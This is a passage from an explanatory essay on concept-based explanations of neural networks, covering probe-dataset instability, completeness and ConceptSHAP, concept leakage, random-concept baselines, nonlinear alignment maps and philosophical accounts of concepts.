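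Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the probe datasets contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To estimate how much this limits any explanation, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer could use all the network's visual features, not only the labelled concepts, but it matched the original predictions on only 75.7% of the ADE20k pictures and 63.7% of the Pascal pictures. In a similar test on bird photographs, where the training and probe pictures resemble each other, the match was 89.3%. They therefore advise choosing a probe dataset similar to the training data, but admit that few labelled datasets exist.

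The experiment covers a single scene classifier, but later work has measured related kinds of instability. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how a vector varies with the random examples used for contrast. They found, in theory and in experiments on four types of data, that the variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many halves the typical deviation. More random examples therefore make a vector reproducible for a given source of pictures, but they would not make the ADE20k and Pascal vectors agree, because each would converge to a different value.

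Canizales and colleagues test whether the most frequent explanations from one set of images recur in another set on which the network behaves in the same way. They list the most frequent explanations for each set, and their score is the number of explanations in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten with eight in common would score 8/12, or 0.67. Longer explanations tend to score lower, because two explanations that differ by a single concept count as different. Both sets of images come from the same collection, so a high score doesn't show that the explanations would recur in a different dataset.

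### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

An explanation of "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first detects the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is unlikely if "toilet" is harder to learn than "bathroom". To check, they fitted a linear classifier for each concept to the activations of a network trained on a large general collection of images. They compared how well these classifiers performed on the concepts with how well the networks being explained performed on the classes.

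Their measure, average precision, is high if the pictures that contain a concept rank near the top by the classifier's score. Average precision tends to be lower for rarer things, so they normalised it as if every concept were as rare as one class (one picture in 365 for scenes and one in 200 for birds). For the scene classifier, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

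In Interpretable Basis Decomposition's explanations of ten random scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts for each scene was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". But four of the five concepts for "water park" were easier to learn than the scene, or nearly as easy, including "roller coaster" at 73.0%.

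The very low figures partly reflect the normalisation. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the birds with black wings and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one bird in 200 has black wings, only about 4% of the flagged birds will have them, compared with two thirds if one bird in five does. The comparison also favours the classes, because the networks were trained on those directly, while the concept classifiers used activations learned for another purpose. Activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, which were trained on the bird attributes, had an average error of only 3% on them.

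Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are learnable, and that explanations should use only easily learnable concepts. This is probably too strong. If eleven independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 92% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms reliably even if it often misidentifies individual fixtures. Real detectors make correlated mistakes, which reduces the benefit, but a concept that is hard to learn may still belong in the explanation. If a concept is much harder to learn than the class it is meant to explain, that is a better reason to test whether the network uses the concept than to exclude it.

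### How many concepts people can use

The explanations in this literature draw on long lists of concepts. NetDissect uses 1,197, Interpretable Basis Decomposition uses 660, and the bird bottleneck uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test how many concepts readers can handle. Three groups saw photographs with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present. A computer used the ticks to score four possible scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the network would predict. A fourth group saw ten example pictures of each scene instead of concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would give the network's answer the highest score, so participants who recognised every concept could find the answer by choosing the top-scoring scene.

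| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | not applicable |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer in total but spent less time on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, and they missed more concepts. The concept groups' predictions were derived from the concepts people ticked, and were hardly better than the predictions from example pictures. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations between 22 and 30 percentage points, so differences of a few points between the groups mean little.

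In another part of the study, participants saw how many of the network's predictions an explanation could reproduce with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the version they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these results. The limit rests mainly on preference, since predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32 concepts and the study did not test them with 64. Participants had little experience with machine learning, and developers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations.

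The limit applies to the concepts a reader has to look at, which can be far fewer than the whole set. *ConSim* (2025) measures how well explanations help a reader predict a classifier's output, using a language model as the reader. In its sample prompts, most of the short professional biographies come with only one to four numbered concepts, each marked plus or minus. A set of hundreds of concepts can therefore give short explanations if few of them matter for any one text.

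Replacing people with a language model makes such tests much cheaper but adds a new source of error. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) set out to reproduce *ConSim*'s findings on three of its four datasets and then examined the method's weaknesses. The main weakness, stated in the paper's subtitle, is that such simulators "can bypass explanations". If a simulator can guess a person's profession from the biography alone, a correct prediction does not show that the concepts helped.

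### Experts, annotators and language models

Experts are the obvious source of a concept set. The ten concepts in Koh and colleagues' x-ray grader are ones radiologists already use, so a radiologist can check and correct them. But an expert's list will omit cues that experts don't look for, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, even if the network depends on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes more generally that probes can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and have defined precisely enough to label.

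Offering the expert several sets of concepts makes the choice less final. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tests methods that propose alternative sets for the same task. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, every method included the known correct explanation among its first three proposals. When the methods proposed concepts one at a time, they found four of the five correct concepts in 20 attempts and missed blood pressure. A doctor would probably notice that blood pressure was missing, but someone without medical training might not.

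Most image explanations use concepts chosen by the people who commissioned and labelled a dataset, often for other purposes. The standard collection, Broden, combines four earlier datasets and has labels for objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures, so an analyst using it cannot explain a classifier in terms of the mood of a picture or the relation between two people in it. Even a small rule for selecting labels can matter. The bird bottleneck keeps only attributes that are usually present in at least ten of the 200 species, which removes the markings a birdwatcher would look for first, those unique to one species.

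Concept labels are also expensive, so researchers have turned to language models. Two image methods from 2023, label-free concept bottleneck models and LaBo, used GPT-3 to describe what each class looks like and took their concepts from the descriptions. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, supplied the concept values, so nobody had to label the images with concepts. But GPT-3's description of a zebra depends on what people have written about zebras, not on how a particular classifier recognises them. If the classifier relies on dry grass in the background, a list of only stripes, hooves and a mane will miss it.

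*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes similar methods for text, in which language models propose or refine the concepts for a classifier, and notes that many of them depend on an explicit list of concepts. Its own method needs no list because it learns concept dimensions inside the network, but someone must then work out what each dimension means. When a language model also assigns the concept values, a network trained on those values can learn the language model's mistakes as facts. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring this risk. Its own method estimates how reliable each label is and uses that estimate in training.

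The most ambitious proposals build the concepts into a language model from the start. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design decision, alongside attention and the division of text into tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report on a model of this kind, Steerling-8B, which their company, Guide Labs, developed. It has eight billion parameters and a layer of concepts just before the output. They found no existing concept list broad enough for such a model, so they built one in several steps:

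1. They took 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with words and phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by similarity of meaning. The language model rated how coherent each group was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 groups with low ratings.
3. The language model named and described the remaining groups. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, which left more than 33,000 concepts.
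4. They trained a smaller network to apply the concepts to the whole training text of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels, including short lists the team wrote itself for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment. Each step leaves something out. A web passage is only about 150 tokens long, so a property that emerges over many pages, such as an unreliable narrator, is unlikely to be tagged. Madsen and colleagues note that later steps cannot recover a concept the tagging missed. The coherence ratings also remove patterns that the language model cannot easily name, even if they would help to predict text.

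Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Madsen and colleagues say that these shares reflect the composition of the training text rather than an editorial choice. But they balanced their sample across web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions and answers, and a sample with more fiction or private correspondence would probably have produced a different list.

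The study also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For 100 of them, nine people saw only the words most closely associated with each concept and tried to name it. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, people then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The model is therefore good at naming a group of related words, at least in this small sample. The study did not test whether people would have divided the subject matter into these groups themselves.

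When developers train a model several times, a fixed list of concepts lets them compare the resulting models directly. Two networks with equal accuracy can work differently inside, and explanations fitted afterwards may then use different terms for each. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by giving every model the same concepts, although any gap in the list then affects all of them. To catch what the list misses, Steerling-8B also has a much larger number of "unknown" concepts, which it learns without labels or names. In their tests, the concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the size of the model's output scores, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts.

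## When the concepts account for the model's behaviour

Madsen and colleagues could measure how much of Steerling-8B's output comes from its concepts because they built a concept layer into the model. An ordinary network has no such layer, so an analyst who chooses a set of concepts still has to find out whether they account for the network's behaviour or only correlate with its answers.

### The completeness score

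Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, test this by making the network answer from the concept values alone. They split the model at one layer. The concept map g reads the concept values from the activations there, a trained decoder d tries to rebuild the activations from those values, and the rest of the network, h, answers from the rebuilt activations. The completeness of a concept set C is

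η(C) = (A_C − A_0) / (A_m − A_0),

where A_m is the accuracy of the original model, A_0 is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_C is the best accuracy that h(d(g(x))) reaches with any decoder d.

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a zebra, and half the photographs do. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and the network is right 90% of the time. If the network is right 82% of the time when it has only the values of "striped" and "has hooves", the completeness of those two concepts is (0.82 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8.

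These accuracies are measured against the true labels, so the score doesn't directly measure how often the version that uses only concepts agrees with the original network. If each is right on 90% of the photographs but they make their mistakes on different ones, the completeness is 1 even though they disagree on one photograph in five.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. In the toy model that outputs 1 for "exactly one of red and round", someone who knows only whether an object is red can do no better than guess, so "red" alone has a completeness of 0. The same is true of "round", but the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues use a longer version of this example to show what TCAV can miss. TCAV measures the effect of a small step along one concept at a time, and ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from enough to recover the model's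 answers.

### Dividing the score among concepts

To find out how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. They call their version ConceptSHAP. For a set of k concepts, the share of concept i is

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. In other words, one adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the completeness rises when i joins, and takes the average.

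In the zebra example, suppose "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.6 and "has hooves" alone has 0.4. "Striped" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if it comes second. Its share is the average, 0.5. "Has hooves" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. In the toy model, "red" and "round" each add 0 if they come first and 1 if they come second, so each has a share of 0.5.

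ConceptSHAP is the only division that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Two concepts that always add the same amount get the same share.
- A concept that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If one combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An algorithm found four concepts without labels, and together they had a completeness of 0.97. Typical words were "worst" and "awful" for one concept and "excellent" and "wonderful" for another. The concepts' reported shares of the completeness are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 rather than 0.97, perhaps because the researchers estimated them. Calculating the shares exactly is easy for four concepts, but the same method found 53 concepts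 in a classifier of animal pictures, and an exact calculation for those needs the completeness of 2^53 sets, about 9 × 10^15. One of the 53 was a grass texture, which was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

### Rebuilding the activations

Kůr and colleagues measure completeness against the model's own outputs instead of the true labels. Their unifying framework describes many methods for discovering concepts as a pair of functions, an encoder that reads concept values from a layer and a decoder that rebuilds the layer from them. It then compares three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

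- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the distance between the model's output and the output that h gives from the rebuilt activations.
- The completeness error is the smallest distance from the model's output that any function of the concept values can reach.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

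where L limits how much h can magnify a change in the activations. The proof is short. Decoding and then applying h is one function of the concept values, so the best function can't do worse. And if h magnifies distances at most threefold, activations that are off by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3. An analyst who trains a decoder to rebuild activations, without looking at any outputs, therefore gets a guarantee about the outputs as well.

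The framework also covers explanations that give each concept a contribution to one output. Ideally, the contributions and a constant add up to that output. Kůr and colleagues show that if the decoder and h only take weighted sums and add constants, three common ways to calculate contributions agree and add up exactly to the output from the rebuilt activations. This leaves only the fidelity error.

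The toy model shows what can happen otherwise. Its output is 0 both for the red ball and when neither concept is present, so the contributions of "red" and "round" should add up to 0. One method, insertion, measures how much each concept raises the output on its own. It gives each concept a contribution of 1, for a total of 2. Another method, occlusion, measures how much removing a concept lowers the output. Removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so each contribution is −1 and the total is −2. Kůr and colleagues also give a limit on this kind of error, which depends on how sharply the combined function bends.

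In tests of the bounds on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier split. For a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the error in contributions was hundreds of times too large to be useful. The guarantees also require a decoder, so they do not directly apply to a single concept that a user defines by examples, as in TCAV.

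A more basic limitation is that the guarantees cover only recovery. If an analyst declares each of the 2,048 activations before the last layer to be a concept, the decoder has nothing to reconstruct and all three errors are zero. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

### The answer as a concept

An even easier way to reach a completeness of 1 is to add the concept "the network answers zebra" to C, although a sum with only that term explains nothing. ConceptSHAP doesn't reveal this problem. If C contains this concept and "striped", which has a completeness of 0.6 on its own, the answer gets a share of 0.7 and "striped" gets 0.3. These shares look sensible, although "striped" adds nothing once the answer is known.

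One cannot forbid concept sets that determine the network's answer, because a complete set is defined as one that does. Forbidding single concepts that determine the answer does not work either. Suppose one concept is "photographed on an even date", and a second is present when the date is even and the network answers "zebra", or when the date is odd and it answers something else. If dates and answers are unrelated and evenly split, neither concept helps to predict the answer alone, but together they determine whether it is "zebra", just as "red" and "matched" determine "round".

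The second concept is a problem because nobody can apply it without first running the network. By contrast, a person can judge "the picture shows a zebra" by looking at the picture. An explanation that uses this concept can therefore be checked, and it fails on the pictures that the network gets wrong. It's still a poor explanation, because it shows that the network is usually right but not how. A concept whose value comes from the network can't be checked in this way unless its meaning is fixed independently.

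### Leakage

In trained models, information about the answer usually enters the concept values through differences in their size. Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives "striped" a value of 0.95 for zebras and 0.85 for tigers. If values above 0.5 count as "present", the concept is correct in every picture. But the combining function f can separate zebras from tigers using this number alone, even though the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 has nothing to do with stripes.

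Training f and g together encourages such codes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs when g is trained first, on the concepts alone. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed all fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were absent from every picture, so a model that relied only on them should have been right 50% of the time, but the trained model was right 69% of the time.

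This happens because g outputs a probability that depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A picture that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher value. These small differences record where each picture lies among the others, and they helped distinguish odd digits from even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that if the predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, it does not follow that tremors and the disease are closely related in the data.

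Leakage can also hide the fact that a concept is missing. In another experiment, three independent quantities were each positive or negative, and the model had to decide whether at least two were positive. The concept set covered only two of them. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer, and when they differ, one has to guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, but their own network trained on the true concept labels reached 75%.) The jointly trained bottleneck model was more than 90% accurate when the weight on concept errors was low, because it had encoded the third quantity in the values for the other two. Raising the weight reduced the accuracy.

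Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not help, because the unit did not reliably learn it. A method that removes correlations between the concept values did not help either. Two values can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if v is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then v and v² are uncorrelated, even though v determines v².

The most direct remedy is to round concept values to 0 or 1 before they reach f. Rounded values are called hard, and unrounded ones soft. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on two artificial tasks where the concepts carried no information about the answer, soft values gave high accuracy, while hard values gave about 50%, as expected from uninformative concepts. Averaging soft values over several runs of a partly randomised network did not stop the leakage.

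*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the mutual information between the answer and the learned concept values with that between the answer and the true concept labels. If the first is larger, the learned values contain information about the answer that the concepts do not. In the task with the missing quantity, the answer amounts to one bit, and the two labelled concepts supply half a bit because they settle the answer half the time. Learned values that supplied 0.9 bits would leak 0.4 bits. The paper distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where the value for one concept contains information about another. Leakage between concepts can help a model correct its errors. For instance, if the bone spur in an x-ray is blurred, the values for other signs of arthritis may make up for it.

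Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe many other remedies, though they mistakenly reverse Mahinpei and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft values. One remedy adds a side channel that gives information the concepts lack a legitimate way to reach the output, which makes the explanation by concepts openly incomplete. Sinha and Zhang compare ten architectures and credit only four with preventing leakage. Researchers also dispute whether leakage is always a fault, and one 2026 paper is titled *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

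In the bird results of Koh and colleagues, the jointly trained model made fewer errors than the other two. Some of that advantage may come from leakage of information unrelated to wings and beaks.

### Meaningless concepts that work

A concept set that predicts well should be compared with a meaningless set of the same size. Mahinpei and colleagues tested meaningless concepts on pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each "concept" by drawing a random flat boundary through the space of possible pictures, and a picture had the concept if it fell on one side. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

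| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given all the pixels was 99% accurate. With a hundred random concepts, most of the relevant information in the picture passes through the bottleneck, although none of the concepts means anything.

The column for hard values is compatible with *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, which holds that hard values cannot leak. The random concepts were useful even with their exact labels, so no information had to leak. A hundred yes-or-no answers about where a picture lies locate it fairly well, whatever the questions are. Rounding prevents a value from containing more than its label without making the label meaningful.

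The same holds for directions in a layer. If a layer has 512 units, 512 random directions will almost always have a completeness of 1, because they give 512 equations for 512 unknowns and so determine all the activations. A high score for a large set of concepts is therefore weak evidence until one subtracts the score of a random set.

Text descriptions of classes need a similar control. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, and an earlier method improved its accuracy by adding GPT-written descriptions, such as the typical parts of an animal. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced these descriptions with random words and strings of characters, and the accuracy was about the same. The class names remained in the texts, so CLIP could still classify mostly by those. The gain in accuracy was therefore not evidence that the descriptions' meaning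 mattered, even though they looked like reasons for the classification. Adding broad concepts that clarified ambiguous class names did improve accuracy further, so meaning can help when it supplies information the name lacks.

### Present in the network or used by it

Completeness and accuracy measure whether one can recover the answer from the concept values, not whether the network uses the concepts. If every zebra in a collection stands in dry grass and no other animal does, "dry grass" predicts the answer "zebra" as well as "striped" does, even if the network ignores the background. To test whether the network uses the grass, one has to change the grass and leave the stripes alone.

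Yeh and colleagues did a simple test of this kind with their film reviews, adding five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review. On a scale where 1 is positive, the average output was 0.516 before the change. Phrases from the concept around "worst" and "awful" lowered it to 0.103, and phrases from the concept around "excellent" raised it to 0.678. The network therefore responds to such phrases, but each phrase also contains other words, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the concept.

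The results also differ from the ConceptSHAP shares. A concept of milder negativity, with words such as "not" and "too", had the largest share of the four, 0.306, but adding it lowered the output only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsher one misses. Adding a concept can therefore have a strong effect even if the concept contributes less than others to accuracy over a whole collection.

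Another test is to remove the evidence for a concept. In a study that Sinha and Zhang describe, researchers masked the part of a picture that showed a concept, and bottleneck models still gave values for that concept. The models must have inferred those values from the rest of the picture. A user who reads "black beak: present" would reasonably assume that the model had detected a beak.

Overwriting a concept value, as a radiologist can in the x-ray grader, shows that f uses the value, but leakage makes the effect hard to interpret. In the example with zebras and tigers, suppose the model gives a tiger in poor light a value of 0.4 for "striped", and a user corrects it to 1. The user means that the animal has stripes, but f maps a value near 1 to "zebra", so the correction causes a new error. Sinha and Zhang consider it an open question how well such corrections work in practice.

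### Reading an algorithm into an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions inside a network can't confirm an explanation unless we restrict how the concept may be encoded in the activations. Without such a restriction, changing the supposed "striped" part of the activations may change the output exactly as our explanation predicts, even if the network doesn't work the way we say.

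Causal abstraction is a method that compares a network with a simpler algorithm. One task used to study it has sentences about two people. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

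To find this variable in a network, an analyst trains an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. Some of these numbers stand for the variable. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on two sentences, for example one where the first person gives and one where the second does.
2. Apply the map to both sets of activations, and copy the numbers for the variable from one list into the other.
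3. Reverse the map to get new activations, and let the network continue from there.
4. Check whether it gives the name that the algorithm gives after the same exchange.

The share of successful checks is the interchange intervention accuracy. Analysts usually allow only linear maps, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task has a perfect match in every network that meets five assumptions:

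- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital pictures.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This can happen because of the assumptions about activations. A layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input. Each output also has some activations that produce it, so the map can select activations that make the network give the required answer. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network only converts the result into an output.

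The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that do not solve the task. For the sentences with names, Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% at every model size even when the weights were still random, so that the model had learned nothing about names or gifts. In a second task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs matched, meaning that either both pairs consisted of equal items or neither did. On this task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% on an untrained network.

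Complex maps did not always succeed. One algorithm for the second task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the maps they trained. The map for the name task also did badly when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. But in their other tests the maps worked on new inputs, so success on new inputs of the same kind does not rule out an empty match.

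For the largest language model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests an advantage for linear maps but cannot turn it into an argument for them. Sometimes a linear map was more accurate than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. They call this a dilemma because simple maps may miss concepts that the network stores in a complicated way, complex maps may appear to find concepts that the network lacks, and no principle determines how complex a map should be.

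### Restrictions on the concept map

All these cases arise because, when g can be any function, it can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network or to f. The restrictions that prevent this differ between models with a built-in bottleneck and explanations of an existing network.

In a bottleneck model, g is itself a deep network. Requiring it to be linear in the pixels would be pointless, since no weighted sum of pixels detects a bone spur, so the concepts' meaning has to restrict it instead. The concept values should agree with the judgement of people who don't know the model's answer, including in cases where a concept doesn't match its usual answer, such as striped animals that aren't zebras. The values also should not predict the answer better than those people's labels do. Both requirements are needed because a radiologist who reads "bone spur" will take it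 to mean a bone spur and nothing else.

When an analyst explains an existing network, g consists of the network's own layers followed by a map that the analyst adds. The layers can be arbitrarily complicated because the network itself performs that computation. The added map should compute as little as possible because its computation is the analyst's contribution. A linear map is a natural choice because the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so that layer can pick up a concept that lies along a direction without further processing.

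The other justification for linear maps is empirical. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring observation that high-level concepts behave approximately like directions, although trained networks seldom match the ideal that simple theories predict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) could cite no variable that a pretrained large language model demonstrably stores in a nonlinear form and uses. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have such representations, and Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear concepts in general to be strong. The square of tigers, zebras, lions and cows shows how a linear map would miss a nonlinear concept.

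Linearity does not guarantee a genuine concept either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link features that have no causal connection, and so produce what looks like the variable an analyst is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, with harder tests.

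Linearity is therefore a reasonable default, and an analyst who uses a nonlinear map has to justify the choice. The same kind of map, with the same amount of training, should fail on an untrained network and with randomly chosen concepts, and it should succeed on names, animals or hospitals that were not in its training data. By this standard, the eight-layer map is not evidence of how language models keep track of who gave the mango to whom, since it did just as well on untrained models.

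## The objection that the difficulty returns in the notion of a concept

To compare a concept map with people's judgement, or with a set of random concepts, we must already be able to tell a human concept from a meaningless one. Someone who wanted to know what it means to explain a network may therefore feel cheated. They are told that an explanation restates the network's behaviour in concepts the user understands, but they wanted to know what "understands" means.

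Some published definitions are openly circular in this way. Lee and colleagues quote one that describes concepts as "human-interpretable high-level features of the input data" that matter for the model's decisions. If we then define interpretability in terms of concepts, each term depends on the other. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) adopts Molnar's broad characterisation of a concept as "an abstract idea, such as a color, an object, or even an idea", and adds that concepts must be meaningful to end-users.

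Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on philosophy of language and AI, use a story to show why this matters to the person who needs the explanation. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the input, a list of about 100,000 integers, and lets her watch the calculation. She points to one neuron's output, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank replies that it means nothing on its own. She then asks for a concept-based explanation: was the problem her income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter? But Lucie also asks what makes the 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. She could ask the same about any concept the bank offered her, such as what makes a number inside the network stand for "late payments" rather than something that usually accompanies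 them.

### The argument in four steps

One can state the objection as an argument:

1. To explain a model is to give an allowed combination of human-level concepts that reproduces its output.
2. To apply this definition, one needs a test for whether a property is a human-level concept.
3. A test that appeals to human understanding uses the notion that the definition was supposed to clarify. A test that doesn't will admit contrived properties, such as "striped or photographed on a Tuesday". A fixed list avoids the need for a test, but its contents are arbitrary.
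4. The definition therefore moves the difficulty from "explanation" to "concept" without reducing it.

The definition of explanation relies heavily on the term "human-level concept", which it does not define. Every definition leaves some words undefined. If we define a triangle as a closed figure with three straight sides, "straight" remains undefined, but this causes no trouble because people who disagree about triangles can still agree about straight lines. The objection has force only if "human-level concept" is about as unclear as "explanation" was before it was defined.

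The definition in the opening step is narrower than ordinary usage, since it requires the user to understand a human-level concept already, and explanations often teach new concepts. A mechanic explaining an engine noise may first have to show the customer what a worn bearing is. Children also acquire new concepts. *Concepts* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) mentions weight and density, which children learn to tell apart when they develop a theory of matter. One could relax the definition so that the user only has to understand each concept by the time she uses the explanation. This seems right, but it makes a test more urgent, since people can learn a great many odd properties if someone teaches them.

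The demand for a test is too strong. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge since 1963, when Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional one, justified true belief, yet teachers can still usually tell whether a pupil knows an answer or has guessed it. Similarly, nobody needs a test to see that "bone spur" is a concept for a radiologist. A test is necessary only for disputed cases, such as "texture 17" or a group of related words that half of all readers can't name. Such cases are common enough in real networks to justify this weaker demand.

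### Definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories

A theory of what concepts are might provide the test. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed four main accounts of what a person knows when she has a concept, and each resembles a way of building a concept map.

On the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The stock example is "bachelor", which breaks down into "unmarried" and "man". A concept map of this kind would be a short list of yes-or-no questions. The account is attractive because the same conditions explain how people learn the concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. However, very few definitions are uncontroversial. The account also doesn't explain why people are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

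In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people sort things by prototypes, or sets of typical properties. Suppose "has feathers" is worth 3 points, "flies" 2, "lays eggs" 2 and "sings" 1, and anything that scores at least 5 is a bird. A robin scores 8 and a penguin 5, so the penguin only just qualifies. A bat scores 2, so it is not a bird. This method is a weighted sum with a threshold, much like the linear classifier behind a concept activation vector. Prototypes work well for quick judgements but less well for considered ones. For example, if a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, still call it a dog.

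According to exemplar theories, people store particular examples and compare new things with them. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) gives the example that someone might recognise spoons by remembering a metal one and a wooden one. Crabbé and van der Schaar's regions work similarly. The square of tigers, zebras, lions and cows shows how this differs from a prototype. The two striped animals and the two plain ones have the same average, the centre of the square, so someone could tell striped from plain by remembering the four corners but not by remembering only the averages.

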